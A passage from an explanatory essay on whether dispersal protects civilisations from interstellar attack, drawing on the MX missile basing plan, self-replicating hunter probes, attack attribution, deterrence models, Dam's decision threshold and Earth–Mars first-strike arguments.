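Each surviving missile would have carried ten warheads. The Soviet Union could have had 5,928 warheads on its multiple-warhead missiles without any special effort, but would have needed some of them to attack the remaining silos. It could have had up to 8,200 under SALT II, an arms treaty it signed with the United States in 1979. Neither total would have been enough to aim two warheads at every shelter.

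All this depended on concealment. If Soviet intelligence had learned which shelters were full, an attack with five warheads per target would have taken 1,000 warheads instead of 23,000. The Air Force therefore planned to move dummy missiles as well as real ones, so that a full shelter would look the same as an empty one to any sensor. It even had to keep a missile's radio messages from revealing its position.

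At the same time, the treaty required each side to let the other count its missiles. One design put the shelters in trenches with removable roofs. Crews would open the roofs so that Soviet satellites could count the missiles, then close them before moving the missiles again. *Arms Control Considerations and MX Basing Options*, another chapter of the 1981 report, pointed out that the empty shelters were also a problem, because a country with thousands of spares could quickly fill them from a secret stockpile. The other side would therefore see decoy shelters as room for more weapons.

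Soule and Davison costed a slightly different design, with 310 missiles and 5,500 shelters. The United States would have to spend about $35 billion in 1980 prices for 1,000 of its warheads to survive an attack. Another 5,500 shelters would add up to $14 billion, or about $2.5 million each. If Soviet warheads were 85 per cent reliable, destroying each extra shelter would take 1.18 of them on average, so the ratio of Soviet to American costs would fall below 1 if the Soviet Union could add warheads for less than about $2.2 million each.

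The Soviet Union could have added warheads without building a new missile for each one. It could have reached about 15,000 by fitting its existing missiles with more and smaller warheads, and about 23,000 by adding missiles as well. Keeping 1,000 American warheads safe would then have cost $48 billion or $63 billion, respectively. Relative to the original plan, the increase to $63 billion comes to about $1.6 million for each extra Soviet warhead.

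Most of the money would have gone on shelters that only absorbed the attack. The first 500 surviving warheads would have cost $31 billion, but raising the number to 2,000 would have cost only another $10 billion. A half-finished system would have been a very poor investment, since an attacker with warheads to spare could have targeted all of it.

GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, warned in February 1981 that without a treaty the Soviet Union could build enough weapons to neutralise the MX missile. Carter had already asked the Senate to put off ratifying the treaty after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The arms control chapter described a possible arms race in which the United States could not stop building shelters until they outnumbered the warheads threatening them, and the Soviet Union would find it hard to stop adding warheads until it saw that the building had ended.

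There were also political objections. According to the Heritage Foundation's *MX Deployment*, the incoming Reagan administration was sure it needed the missile but uneasy about the shelters, and appointed a panel in March 1981 to review the choice. Many people in Nevada and Utah did not want such a large construction project, or such a large target, on their land. The Office of Technology Assessment found five ways of basing the missile that seemed feasible, but all had serious risks, high cost or other significant drawbacks. It also found that hardly any protection would be ready before the end of the decade.

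President Reagan cancelled the shelter plan in October 1981. He argued that the Soviet Union could build missiles faster than the United States could build shelters, and just as cheaply. The Air Force eventually put 50 MX missiles into existing silos, whose vulnerability had been the reason for the plan.

The MX plan shows that more targets do not always favour the defender. It relied on secrecy that nobody had tested over decades, and because the ratio was close to 1, it also relied on the enemy's restraint. Some of these difficulties would be smaller in space. The Soviet Union knew where all the shelters were, so it would have spent nothing on finding them. An attacker in space would not know the position of a moving habitat, and finding it may cost much more than hitting it.

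A shelter in Nevada also had no use except to draw fire. People live and work in habitats, so a growing civilisation would build many of them anyway, and making them separate targets would add only the cost of moving them apart and making each self-sufficient. Empty decoys would be less attractive than in Nevada, because each would have to give off as much heat as an inhabited place.

### Hunters that copy themselves

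An attacker could avoid most of this burden if its weapons could copy themselves. A self-replicating machine could land on an asteroid, use the material to make copies, and send them out to look for habitats. The attacker would have to supply only the original, because the rest would be made from material in the target's region. After 30 doublings there would be a billion machines. After 50 there would be about 10^15, and if each had a mass of 1,000 tonnes, together they would take slightly more material than there is in Ceres, the largest body in the asteroid belt. If they were spread evenly through a disc-shaped galaxy 100,000 light years across and 1,000 thick, each would have to search a cube about 12,000 AU on a side.

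The copies could double much faster than they could spread across the galaxy, which would take about a million years at a tenth of light speed. Their great advantage over a single strike is that they could keep searching. If a hidden habitat has a 1 per cent chance of being discovered in any century, its chance of staying hidden for 1,000 centuries is 0.99^1,000, or 0.00004. The same calculation made it likely that at least one of 1,000 habitats would survive a single attack, but here it means that each habitat would almost certainly be found. The copies could also stay to prevent any recovery.

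These machines are the "deadly probes" that Brin considered as an explanation for why we have detected no other civilisations. Anders Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong applied game theory to that scenario in *Hunters in the Dark*. Hunters matter to the decision to strike because they could bring C close to zero and p close to 1, even against a widely dispersed civilisation. Of the weapons limited to known physics, they most seriously challenge the argument that attacking a dispersed civilisation takes too many resources. Whether anyone should release them depends on how well the defender can suppress them and on what they might eventually do to the sender.

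A hunter is most vulnerable while it reproduces. It has to mine, refine and manufacture, which produces heat in places where a watchful defender expects none. Destroying one factory early also prevents all its descendants. Suppose each hunter tries to build m new factories, and the defender destroys a fraction d of them before they can reproduce. The hunters multiply only if m(1 − d) exceeds 1. With m = 2, the defender must destroy more than half, and with m = 10, more than nine in ten. If each hunter scatters 1,000 seeds, the defender must destroy more than 99.9 per cent of them, which would be very difficult across a whole galaxy.

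The defender can also use machines that copy themselves. Its guards would take as little effort to build as the attacker's hunters, and they can start with the defender's factories, maps and sensors. The habitats may multiply too. At 1 per cent a year, their number grows about 2.7-fold in a century, so hunters that found only 1 per cent of them per century would fall further behind. Self-copying therefore makes it easier for the attacker to build enough hunters, but does not necessarily give it the advantage. The outcome depends on which side reproduces faster. A defender that starts early and guards its raw materials is better placed, but a young civilisation without guards might be destroyed before it noticed the attack.

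Controlling the machines is a harder problem for the sender, which cannot recall them from thousands of light years away even if it later decides that its neighbour was harmless. Carl Sagan and William Newman argued in *The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1983) that a prudent civilisation would prevent anyone from building self-replicating interstellar machines, because it could not be confident of controlling them. Their argument covered even peaceful replicators, and machines designed to kill would give a civilisation more reason for caution.

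If each copying has a one in a billion chance of damaging the instruction to spare the sender, a billion copies give a 63 per cent chance of at least one damaged hunter, whose descendants would inherit the fault. Better error checking could greatly reduce this risk. At an error rate of one in 10^15, the chance over a billion copies would be only one in a million, though it would reach 63 per cent over 10^15 copies. Hunters could also compare their instructions with those of their neighbours and destroy any neighbour whose instructions differed.

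Error checking cannot correct a mistake in the original instructions, which every hunter would copy perfectly. The most dangerous mistake would be a poor rule for recognising an enemy. After a million years, the sender's descendants might have different bodies, languages and machines, and its distant colonies might look as foreign to the hunters as the original target did. A password could protect them, but only if they all kept it and no enemy learned it. The sender could correct its mistake only if the hunters accepted new instructions, and an enemy might then find a way to redirect them.

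The sender can weigh these dangers against the danger of waiting. Suppose the hunters are certain to eliminate the neighbour, nobody retaliates, and C equals G. If the hunters have a 2 per cent chance of eventually destroying the sender, it should release them only if h is above 0.02. But that chance keeps growing for as long as the hunters exist. A risk of one in a million each year comes to 63 per cent over a million years, about the time they need to cross the galaxy. The sender could set them to shut down after a fixed period, but then any habitat that stayed hidden for longer would be safe.

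The sender could also keep guards at home to protect itself from its own hunting weapons. The guards would have to keep watch for as long as those weapons survived, and stop nearly every one that came back. The sender would then need much the same permanent defence as a civilisation that had decided to leave its neighbour alone.

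## Who attacked, and who else may respond?

Survivors can punish an attacker only if they find out who it was. In the first section's inequality, a is the chance that they do, and it matters most when the target is dispersed. If a strike has a 90 per cent chance of disarming its target and third parties add a risk of 0.05, lowering a from 0.5 to 0.1 cuts the attacker's total risk of reprisal from about 0.10 to 0.06. If the strike has only a 10 per cent chance of disarming the target, the same change cuts the risk from about 0.48 to 0.14. A dispersed civilisation that cannot trace attacks therefore loses most of its power to punish, although it remains just as difficult to destroy.

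### Tracing an attack

On Earth, a nuclear attacker could hardly stay anonymous. *Colder Wars* points out that satellites track a missile from its launch, and even a bomb smuggled into a port leaves fallout whose mix of isotopes identifies the country that made the material. Gwern Branwen thinks a planetary system would have no similar protection. An attacker could push an object out of the victim's own Kuiper Belt, and survivors who studied the debris would learn only that it came from their own system. Ships from system A could also take an object from system B and throw it at system C, whose survivors would then take revenge on B.

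Pushing the object may be harder to hide than Branwen suggests. A body 40 AU from the Sun orbits at about 4.7 km/s, and an attacker that wants it to fall straight inwards must cancel nearly all of that speed. For an icy body 10 km across, doing this over ten years would take about 18 trillion watts, nearly as much power as humanity uses. If the engines lost a tenth of that as heat, they would give off about 270 times as much heat as an ordinary dark object 100 km across at the same distance. The attacker could save most of the energy by steering the body past Neptune so that the planet's gravity redirects it, but this works only for some orbits. A civilisation that watched its outer system closely might detect the machinery at work, though humanity would probably notice nothing until the object was already falling. Branwen accepts that captured attackers or equipment would be evidence.

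A fast projectile is easier to trace. At 0.9 of light speed it covers 200 light years in about 222 years. The stars hardly move in that time, so anyone who records its direction can trace a nearly straight line back to its source. Roughly 100,000 stars lie within 200 light years of the Sun. A direction accurate to one degree leaves about eight candidates, and one accurate to a tenth of a degree will usually leave only the right star. If the attacker could be up to 1,000 light years away, one-degree accuracy leaves nearly a thousand candidates. To disguise its origin by one degree, the projectile would need thrusters that could change its sideways velocity by about 10,800 km/s. An attacker could more easily launch from an uninhabited system, but it would first have to build an arsenal there.

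Slow objects are much harder to trace, as astronomers found with 3I/ATLAS, a comet from outside the solar system discovered in 2025. *Search for Past Stellar Encounters and the Origin of 3I/ATLAS* (2025) began with about 30 million stars whose positions and motions a European satellite had measured. Another study, *3I/ATLAS* (2025), found 62 stars that had very probably come within about 6.5 light years of the comet. An attacker willing to wait could hide its identity by using a slow weapon, but its victim would have far longer to disperse before the weapon arrived.

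The launch may also leave evidence. Guillochon and Loeb (2015), in *SETI via Leakage from Light Sails in Exoplanetary Systems*, calculated that microwaves spilling past a sail launched between two planets would be detectable for tens of seconds from about 330 light years away. The glow of a rocket travelling at close to light speed would look brighter to anyone it was heading towards, according to *Opportunities for Technosignature Science in the Planetary Science and Astrobiology Decadal Survey* (2022). But *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) points out that a beam perfectly matched to its sail leaks nothing, and an attacker has a strong reason to match them. The light of the launch also always reaches an observer before news of the impact does, so only a civilisation that was already recording that part of the sky would have the evidence.

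### Deterrence when the evidence is poor

Evidence like this usually leaves several suspects, some likelier than others. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) examines how this affects deterrence, with cyberattacks in mind. In its model, one of several potential attackers gets an opportunity to strike a defender. The defender then sees an unreliable signal, so it may miss a real attack, detect one that never happened, or blame the wrong party. It benefits from hitting the culprit and loses by hitting anyone else, so it retaliates only when it is sure enough of who attacked.

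In this model, when one potential attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less. Attacking is then safer for the others, so they do it more often. According to American officials, Russian military hackers exploited this when they attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics through North Korean internet addresses. "Imperfect attribution makes deterrence multilateral," Wolitzky told MIT News. In space, one notoriously violent civilisation would give cover to every quiet neighbour that wanted to strike. Baliga and colleagues also find that an attacker prefers to imitate a rival that is aggressive and easy to identify. In Branwen's example, B would therefore probably be a conspicuous civilisation with a bad reputation, so such a civilisation has good reason to monitor its own comets.

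Better evidence can weaken deterrence. In one of their examples, a single suspect gains a third as much from an attack as it would lose from retaliation. The defender retaliates only if it is at least 50 per cent sure. A warning sign appears after three quarters of attacks, but also a quarter of the time when nobody has attacked. In equilibrium, the suspect attacks at one opportunity in four. The defender then learns to recognise a mark that only this suspect leaves, and finds it after a quarter of all attacks. The mark proves guilt, but its absence now counts in the suspect's favour. The defender therefore retaliates less often after the ambiguous sign, and the suspect attacks at one opportunity in three. Survivors who had learned to recognise a neighbour's engines might likewise hesitate to retaliate if they found no trace of them. Reducing false alarms, by contrast, never weakens deterrence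 in the model.

A defender deters more attacks if it can commit in advance to retaliate more readily than it would want to afterwards. Even then, its best policy may be to hold back when the evidence of who attacked is very ambiguous. An automatic retaliatory fleet would need a rule for how much evidence is enough to fire. If the rule set a low threshold, an attacker could frame an innocent neighbour and let the fleet destroy it, but if it required near certainty, a careful attacker would have little to fear. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) finds that a defender that cannot reliably identify its attacker can sometimes still deter an attack by signalling that it can retaliate.

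In both studies, the victim survives to respond. Baliga and colleagues also assume that it knows all the possible attackers. A civilisation hit from another star may neither survive nor know all the suspects, and punishment may then depend on another civilisation.

### Witnesses, relatives and bait

Any civilisation that destroys a neighbour without provocation is a danger to everyone nearby. Korhonen argues that an attacker must therefore take witnesses into account, including some it has never detected. Chao Yu, quoted by Dam, makes the same point with Liu's image of the hunter who shoots a child: "other high-level hunters may search for the shooter".

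Korhonen notes that spacing works against the attacker either way. If civilisations are far apart, the long targeting lag gives the victim time to spread and arm itself. If they are close together, the victim has less time, but more civilisations can witness the attack. With a million civilisations in the galaxy, about 370 would live within 1,000 light years of a typical victim. If each had an independent one in 1,000 chance of noticing the attack and punishing it, w would be about 0.31. With a hundred thousand civilisations, only about 37 would live within that range, and w would be less than 0.04.

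Each witness may prefer to leave punishing the attacker to another, because it uses up resources and risks a reprisal. This is the volunteer's dilemma again, but the task is now to remove the attacker. At least one of many witnesses will probably act if it would lose little by doing so, but probably none will if the losses would cancel most of the gain. Korhonen thinks witnesses would be more willing to risk attacking than the original attacker was, because their enemy would already have shown that it was willing to strike and revealed some of its weapons. But an observer that had missed the first attack might mistake the punishment for an unprovoked attack.

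Korhonen reasons that if advanced species are rare, any third party that witnesses a strike is probably related to the victim or the attacker, such as a colony or an original home world. The victim's colonies would probably be in contact with it and could warn one another, even if the strike on the home system succeeded completely. The attacker's relatives also have reasons to turn on it, because they compete with it for the same kinds of habitat and might not be spared in a reprisal against the species. Warnings travel no faster than light, so the attacker has time to prepare, but it may know very little about what these third parties can do.

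An advanced civilisation could also set a trap by secretly watching over a young species, or building a decoy that looks like one, and waiting for somebody to attack. Korhonen calls this "bear-baiting". If one in twenty weak-looking targets is bait, a single strike carries only a 5 per cent risk of hitting bait, but an attacker that strikes fifty targets has about a 92 per cent chance of hitting at least one. Bait therefore does little to discourage a civilisation that fears one particular neighbour, but much more to discourage one that destroys everything it finds. Korhonen adds that a paranoid listener must suspect that a friendly broadcast is bait, which would make broadcasting less risky than it seems. This suspicion would protect young civilisations only while attackers believed that enough bait existed, and an attacker could test a suspicious target with a hard-to-trace weapon.

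Witnesses might agree to act together. An alliance could rarely save a member from a surprise attack, because help would arrive too late, but Korhonen thinks that peaceful civilisations would still have an interest in combining against an aggressor. Borisenko (2026) argues in *Strategy for the Search for Communicative Benevolent Extraterrestrial Intelligence* that civilisations which defended one another would outcompete the rest and come to dominate the galaxy. They would not need to keep weapons ready, because they could build them once an aggressor appeared. Borisenko concludes that a member of such a network very probably lives within 100 light years of Earth. That estimate depends on the network having already filled the galaxy, and no search has found it. Borisenko explains this by saying that its members announce themselves about once a decade, with laser flashes lasting about a day,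 which existing searches would miss.

### What one neighbour suggests about others

Jebari and Asker argue that when one civilisation discovers another nearby, both should think it more likely that there are many others, because finding one so close would be an extraordinary coincidence if civilisations were rare. Suppose a civilisation thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the galaxy is crowded. It puts its chance of finding a close neighbour at 50 per cent in a crowded galaxy and 0.1 per cent in a nearly empty one. Finding a neighbour should then raise its estimate of the chance that the galaxy is crowded to about 83 per cent.

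If there are many civilisations nearby and none has attacked, something may be restraining them. Jebari and Asker conclude that if each side assumed the other was unlikely to attack, they would avoid the Hobbesian trap, which is hard to avoid in two-player models of mutual suspicion. Finding a neighbour would then lower h in the inequality.

How far h should fall depends on why civilisations hold back, which Jebari and Asker do not specify. If they fear punishment by witnesses, the same witnesses protect a newcomer, but if they just haven't noticed each other, a newcomer loses that protection when somebody finds it. Survival is also weaker evidence of safety than it appears, because attackers may be slow or far away, and only civilisations that have survived can ask how safe they are. The argument works best for two civilisations that have been visible to each other, and to many others, for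 a very long time.

### Deciding without a complete list

Jebari and Asker expect unseen civilisations to make peace easier, while Korhonen expects them to punish aggression. Dam assumes neither, and asks how far any conclusion about a known neighbour holds when unseen civilisations might do almost anything. Dam calls the list of civilisations the roster, which is open when nobody can know that it is complete. The universe's roster is open because a faint civilisation could always be closer than anyone has noticed.

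In Dam's model, a civilisation V has located a neighbour U. V can strike U at every step for as long as U exists, collaborate with it, or do neither. A step is the time within which a nearby civilisation can respond. V wants to keep its ability to make decisions for as long as possible, so Dam scores each option by the expected number of steps that begin while V still exists. Trade or knowledge counts only if it helps V survive. Unseen civilisations can attack V, strike U or help V, either in response to V's choice or regardless of it.

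Under these conditions, V cannot know that striking is right, even if it knows that U will attack. An unseen civilisation might destroy U before U attacks, and then attack V only if V had struck. V can rule out an alternative for certain only if it has observed that the alternative would destroy it.

V can still choose by weighing probabilities. Suppose that one course beats another by m expected steps if no unseen civilisation acts. Dam proves that it remains better under every belief that gives such action a probability of at most

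m ÷ (m + a(n − 1)).

Here n is the number of steps after the first, and a is V's chance of surviving a step in which nobody attacks it, not the chance of attribution. Above this threshold, the other course is better under at least one belief.

The formula compares the lead m with the most that unseen civilisations could do to reverse it. In the worst case for the course that seemed better, they destroy U at once, attack V if it took that course, and protect V almost perfectly if it took the other. The other course then leads by almost a(n − 1) steps. If this case has probability q and otherwise no unseen civilisation acts, the expected advantage of the course that seemed better is (1 − q)m − qa(n − 1), which is zero at the threshold.

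Dam applies this to a known aggressor, U, that attacks V at every step after the first. V has a 0.9 chance of surviving a step in which it isn't attacked. Each of U's attacks destroys V with probability 0.99, and each of V's strikes destroys U with probability 0.9. If nobody else acts, V's chances of surviving to the start of each step are as follows.

| Course | First step | Second step | Third step | Expected steps |
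|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do neither | 1 | 0.9 | 0.008 | 1.91 |
| Strike | 1 | 0.9 | 0.730 | 2.63 |

Striking leads by 0.722 steps, and a(n − 1) is 0.9, so the threshold is 0.722 ÷ (0.722 + 0.9), or 0.445. Even against a neighbour that is certain to attack, the case for striking is secure only if V thinks the chance that an unseen civilisation will act is at most 44.5 per cent.

The threshold falls as V looks further ahead.

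| Steps after the first | Lead of striking (m) | a(n − 1) | Threshold | Threshold if nobody unseen would help V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.9 | 0.445 | 0.471 |
| 6 | 2.98 | 4.5 | 0.398 | 0.473 |
| 200 | 7.29 | 179.1 | 0.039 | 0.474 |

V has a 10 per cent chance of perishing at each step even if nobody attacks it, so removing U can gain it only about seven steps, however long the period. An unseen helper might keep it alive for all 200 steps. The very low threshold in the last row therefore depends on help that makes survival almost certain. If help raised V's chance of surviving each step only to 0.95, the threshold over 200 later steps would be about 0.30.

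Even without help, the threshold for striking stays below one half, because an unseen civilisation could destroy U on its own and punish V for striking, leaving V worse off than if it had done nothing. The threshold for collaboration can exceed one half, because a partner may give V safety that U's disappearance alone would not. When the aggressor is replaced by a partner that returns V's collaboration, the threshold over sixty later steps is 0.459 if unseen civilisations might help V and 0.85 if they would not.

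Distance also raises the threshold. The figures so far allow for an unseen civilisation close enough to respond within one step. If V assumes that a response would take at least D steps, n − 1 in the formula becomes n − D. For the known aggressor over six later steps, the threshold rises from 0.398 at D = 1 to 0.453, 0.525, 0.623 and 0.768 at D = 2, 3, 4 and 5. At D = 3 or more, V can still have a case for striking when the chance that somebody unseen acts is above one half. But V can only assume that nobody is closer, and that assumption is least safe where civilisations are good at hiding.

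### When a weak attacker displaces a strong one

A strike could provoke unseen attackers, but Dam shows that it could also turn one away, even one that V cannot threaten. Suppose two unseen civilisations want to destroy whatever they can, and each has a single attack. The strong one has already located V, and its attack would succeed 99 per cent of the time. The weak one's attack would succeed only 10 per cent of the time, and it finds V only if V reveals itself by striking U.

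If V does nothing, the strong attacker values an attack on V at 0.891, which is its 0.99 chance of success multiplied by the 0.9 chance that V is still there. That is more than the 0.847 it could gain by attacking elsewhere, so it attacks V. If V strikes U, the weak attacker finds V and attacks first. V is then less likely to be there when the strong attacker's weapon arrives, so the value of attacking V falls to 0.803 and the strong attacker attacks elsewhere. V can expect to survive 4.87 of seven steps if it strikes U, even though U was never going to attack, and only 1.97 if it does nothing.

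The example needs a lot of coincidences. The strong attacker must know what V did and expect the weak one to get there first, and its next-best target must be almost as attractive as V, so nobody should strike a harmless neighbour in the hope of this happening. But the example still affects the inequality in the first section, where w covers only third parties that punish a strike. Strictly, w should be the change the strike makes to the risk from third parties, which could be negative.

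### How to read the threshold

Dam's result does not establish whether V should strike. It limits the case for restraint as much as the case for striking, since unseen civilisations could also attack V for doing nothing. The threshold is based on the least favourable belief consistent with a given probability of unseen action, so a civilisation with a more definite belief can reasonably choose a course even when that probability is above the threshold. Suppose that V, facing the known aggressor over two later steps, puts the probability of unseen action at 0.6, well above the threshold of 0.445. Of that 0.6, it assigns only 0.1 to the least favourable case and 0.5 to cases where striking and restraint would do equally well. Striking still leads by 0.4 × 0.722 − 0.1 × 0.9, or about 0.2 steps.

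V would need evidence for so definite a belief, and experience provides only limited evidence. A civilisation that struck and survived sees what followed the strike, but not what its unseen neighbours would have done if it had waited. Dam shows that hindsight can still sometimes settle which course was better, when the chosen one has already gone better than the alternative could have. Sharing records with other civilisations doesn't help, because their records also contain only what followed the courses they took.

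The model also assumes that an attack either destroys a civilisation or leaves it exactly as it was, so it can represent dispersal only as a lower chance of destruction. If each of the aggressor's attacks had a 10 per cent chance of destroying V instead of 99 per cent, striking would lead by only 0.073 steps over two later steps, and the threshold would fall from 0.445 to about 0.075. A dispersed civilisation could then call a strike the better choice, whatever else it believed, only if it was at least 92.5 per cent sure that nobody unseen would act.

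## When dispersal does not protect

Dispersal does little to protect a civilisation if the civilisation is attacked before it has spread out, if its enemy is close enough to track its settlements, or if the destruction can travel from one settlement to the next by itself. Every civilisation is presumably vulnerable early on, because it starts on a single planet.

### Why a neighbour might attack early

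In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon (1995) asked why states fight when a bargain could spare both sides the lives and wealth that war destroys. One of his answers is the commitment problem, in which a bargain that would suit both sides fails because one of them will later have the power and the motive to break it. A rising state may sincerely offer generous terms today, but it cannot guarantee that it will keep them once it is stronger. A declining rival may therefore prefer to fight while it can still win.

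Suppose an established state and a rising one dispute something worth 100, of which 10 is available now and 90 later. The established state has a 0.9 chance of winning a war now but only a 0.3 chance later, and a war costs each side 10. Fighting now is worth 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 to the established state and 0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0 to the rising one, so both would prefer to split the total 85 to 15. But the rising state can hand over only 10 now. Later it could get 0.7 × 90 − 10 = 53 by fighting, so it would leave the established state at most 37 of the remaining 90. The established state therefore attacks now, because peace would give it at most 10 + 37 = 47, less than the 80 it expects from war.

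Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that bargaining breaks down in this way when power shifts quickly and the shift is large compared with what a war would destroy. If the established state's chance of winning fell only to 0.8, it could get up to 92 from peace and would have no reason to attack.

Dispersal can shift power faster and further than almost anything states have experienced. A civilisation that one strike could destroy today might become practically indestructible before it exchanges a single message with its neighbour. It could promise to stay on its planet, but its neighbour could not rely on that promise, and keeping it would leave the civilisation defenceless.

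An attacker that wants safety rather than a share of some prize should care about this shift only if the neighbour will still be dangerous after it disperses. Korhonen thinks the most threatening civilisation is one that has the industry to send ships between stars but has not colonised other stars, or perhaps even its own planetary system. Because everything it has is in a few places, its leaders might feel threatened by the existence of another civilisation whose intentions they cannot check. Their ships could also destroy a planet. Korhonen applies the same reasoning to isolated colonies.

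A young civilisation may therefore be most dangerous shortly before it becomes hard to destroy. A neighbour that believes this has a reason to strike before the young civilisation launches its first starships. Once dispersal is well under way, the neighbour has more reason to hold back, because a strike is less likely to succeed and the young civilisation has less to fear from its neighbour.

### Can the attack arrive in time?

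Korhonen estimates that humanity will probably need only 100 to 200 years to gain its first permanent foothold in space. The backup settlements around the Sun that Wiblin describes might take up to 1,000 years. If there are a million civilisations, spaced 200 light years apart, a weapon would arrive at least 400 years after the first revealing signal. By then humanity might have had its foothold for two or three centuries but still be 600 years from finishing its backups.

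The table shows how close an attacker must be for its strike to arrive before dispersal is complete, assuming that civilisations are scattered at random and that the attacker launches as soon as it sees the first sign of technology. The strike travels at close to light speed.

| Years needed to disperse | Attacker must be within | Chance of a neighbour that close, with a million civilisations | Chance with 100,000 civilisations |
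|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 light years | 6% | 0.7% |
| 200 | 100 light years | 41% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 500 light years | nearly 100% | 99.9% |

These are the chances that some neighbour could strike in time, whether or not it would want to. They depend heavily on how much dispersal is enough to survive a strike. A foothold that relies on Earth for spare parts would not long survive Earth's destruction, so the bottom row may be more realistic than the top one. Korhonen concludes that aliens who detect humanity by its leaked radio signals would need forces ready within about 100 light years to strike during this century. After that, they would probably face a civilisation with a sizeable presence in space.

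Starting to disperse could provoke an attack by showing a hesitant neighbour that its opportunity is disappearing. But a neighbour 200 light years away would not see the first habitats being built until 200 years later, and its weapon would take at least another 200 years to arrive. By then, a 200-year dispersal would be over, but a 1,000-year one would be less than half finished. Speed matters a great deal because the number of neighbours close enough to interrupt a dispersal grows with the cube of the time it takes. With a million civilisations, about 67 neighbours could interrupt a 1,000-year programme, compared with an average of about 0.5 for a 200-year one.

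Starships are more provocative than habitats. Korhonen imagines a human probe flying through a seemingly empty system and accidentally damaging a civilisation hiding there. That civilisation might see no alternative but to strike back to prevent further "attacks". Korhonen therefore wants mission planners to establish beyond reasonable doubt that a target system has no intelligent life, or that the probe will not look dangerous to any life there, but accepts that a hidden civilisation would be hard to detect. A cautious civilisation could settle its own planetary system first, without sending anything towards others. Staying on one planet to avoid giving offence would be worse, because it would leave the civilisation exposed indefinitely.

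### What Earth's survival shows

Earth has been vulnerable throughout its history, and nobody has destroyed it. Millidge (2025) treats this as some evidence against hostile galaxy-spanning civilisations nearby, because one could build telescopes that see forests and coral reefs from another galaxy. Wiblin considers an attack in the next 1,000 years unlikely because none has come in the last billion years.

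What we can infer about attackers from Earth's survival depends on which sign they react to. Light from the sign has to reach the attacker, and a weapon then has to travel to Earth. If a sign has been visible for 1,000 years, for example, Earth's survival is evidence only about attackers within 500 light years. The table uses Wiblin's figure of a billion years for life and Millidge's estimates for the other two signs.

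| Sign | Visible for about | A weapon could have arrived from within |
|---|---|---|
| Life | 1 billion years | 500 million light years |
| Early civilisation | 5,000 years | 2,500 light years |
| Industrial emissions | 200 years | 100 light years |

Wiblin's inference works well for attackers that destroy any living planet, but it provides almost no evidence about attackers more than 100 light years away that wait for a planet to industrialise. Korhonen doubts that a hostile civilisation would wait, but waiting could save resources if very few living planets ever produce a technological species.

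A more basic objection is that only survivors can ask why they survived. In a 2023 interview with Wiblin, Anders Sandberg gave the example of asteroid impacts. An intelligent species is unlikely to evolve just after a giant impact, so any species that looks back will find that asteroids have recently missed its planet, even in a dangerous universe. Sandberg calls this an anthropic shadow. If hostile aliens had a 50% chance of destroying each planet with life every 100 million years, only one planet in 1,024 would last a billion years. But out of a billion such planets, nearly a million would survive, and the inhabitants of some might conclude that the galaxy was safe.

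The philosopher John Leslie's story of a firing squad suggests that survival can still be evidence. If fifty marksmen all miss a prisoner, he has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose, even though he could not have observed his own death. The story is less helpful if there are billions of prisoners, because a few would survive by luck. Even then, the time intelligence took to evolve on Earth is some evidence, because most surviving observers in a galaxy full of killers would belong to species that evolved quickly. Life on Earth had been visible for a very long time before humans appeared, which mildly favours a safer galaxy unless intelligence can never evolve much faster.

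Sandberg warned against relying much on this kind of reasoning and thinks almost any other evidence should outweigh it. The failed searches for waste heat are better evidence that nearby galaxies contain no civilisation using most of their starlight, because astronomers could have detected such a civilisation even if it had never attacked Earth. But the searches cannot rule out a smaller civilisation with a single powerful weapon.

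### Enemies at close range

The defender's advantage is smaller when its enemy is nearby. Millidge expects attack and defence to be much more evenly matched between neighbouring planetary systems, or between factions that share a galaxy. Beams take years or centuries to arrive instead of millions of years. Projectiles may give less warning, and a galaxy's interior has more background noise to hide them. Millidge still gives the defender a small advantage. Sandberg is confident that defence wins only at the largest scale.

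Within one planetary system, changing course hardly protects a habitat. Mars is between about 3 and 22 light minutes from Earth. An attacker on one planet sees the other as it was 3 to 22 minutes ago, and a beam takes as long again to arrive, so the target has 6 to 44 minutes to move. In that time, a habitat near Mars that changed its velocity by 1 km/s could get only 360 to 2,640 km from its expected position, compared with 84 AU if the attacker were 200 light years away.

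Large numbers can still help at short range if each target is easy to replace. Inkstick, a news site, argues that constellations of thousands of satellites are shifting the balance around Earth decisively towards defence, even though everyone can see where the satellites are. Habitats full of people would be much harder to replace.

*Why a Mars colony would lead to a first strike situation* (Remmelt, 2023) presents the writer Forrest Landry's argument that war between Earth and a Martian colony would be inevitable. Slow communication would make the two planets' cultures and technologies diverge. Eventually neither planet could tell which weapons the other had, only that the other could destroy it at any moment. Landry concludes that one of them "will for sure" strike first, and puts the timescale at up to about 1,000 years.

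Several readers disputed this. Larks pointed out that messages between Britain and Australia once took months without making Australians want to attack, and added that Mars is close enough for people to study there, emigrate and inspect weapons. Landry replied that modern technology makes cultures diverge faster, and that neither Britain nor Australia could have annihilated the other. Daniel_Eth questioned each step of the argument. For example, technology might stop advancing before Mars could support itself, or one planet might be able to watch the other closely. Even if each of four steps had an independent 80 per cent chance of being right, the whole argument would have only about a 41 per cent chance of holding, so its conclusion would be far from inevitable.

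Landry's best point is that Earth and Mars would not share an environment. A country launching a nuclear attack on another country has to worry about damaging its own climate, but Earth could devastate Mars without harming its own air or crops. This removes a restraint on retaliation as well as on the first strike, as Korhonen noted about aliens.

Other writers have made broader versions of the argument. In *Space Colonization and Suffering Risks* (2018), Torres argues that settlers would evolve into many species with different values and weapons, and that no central government could police them across the distances between them. Each would have reason to fear the others, and deterrence would not reliably keep the peace. Daniel Deudney's *Dark Skies* (2020) argues that expansion into space makes catastrophe more likely, partly because anyone who can steer an asteroid away from a planet can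 also steer one towards it. *Space settlement and the time of perils* quotes Deudney's warning that giant lasers might cross the inner solar system "in times comparable to ballistic missiles across terrestrial distances". Deudney accepts that the outer solar system is too large for such rapid attacks, but the article replies that the delay might not matter much if the energy eventually reached its target.

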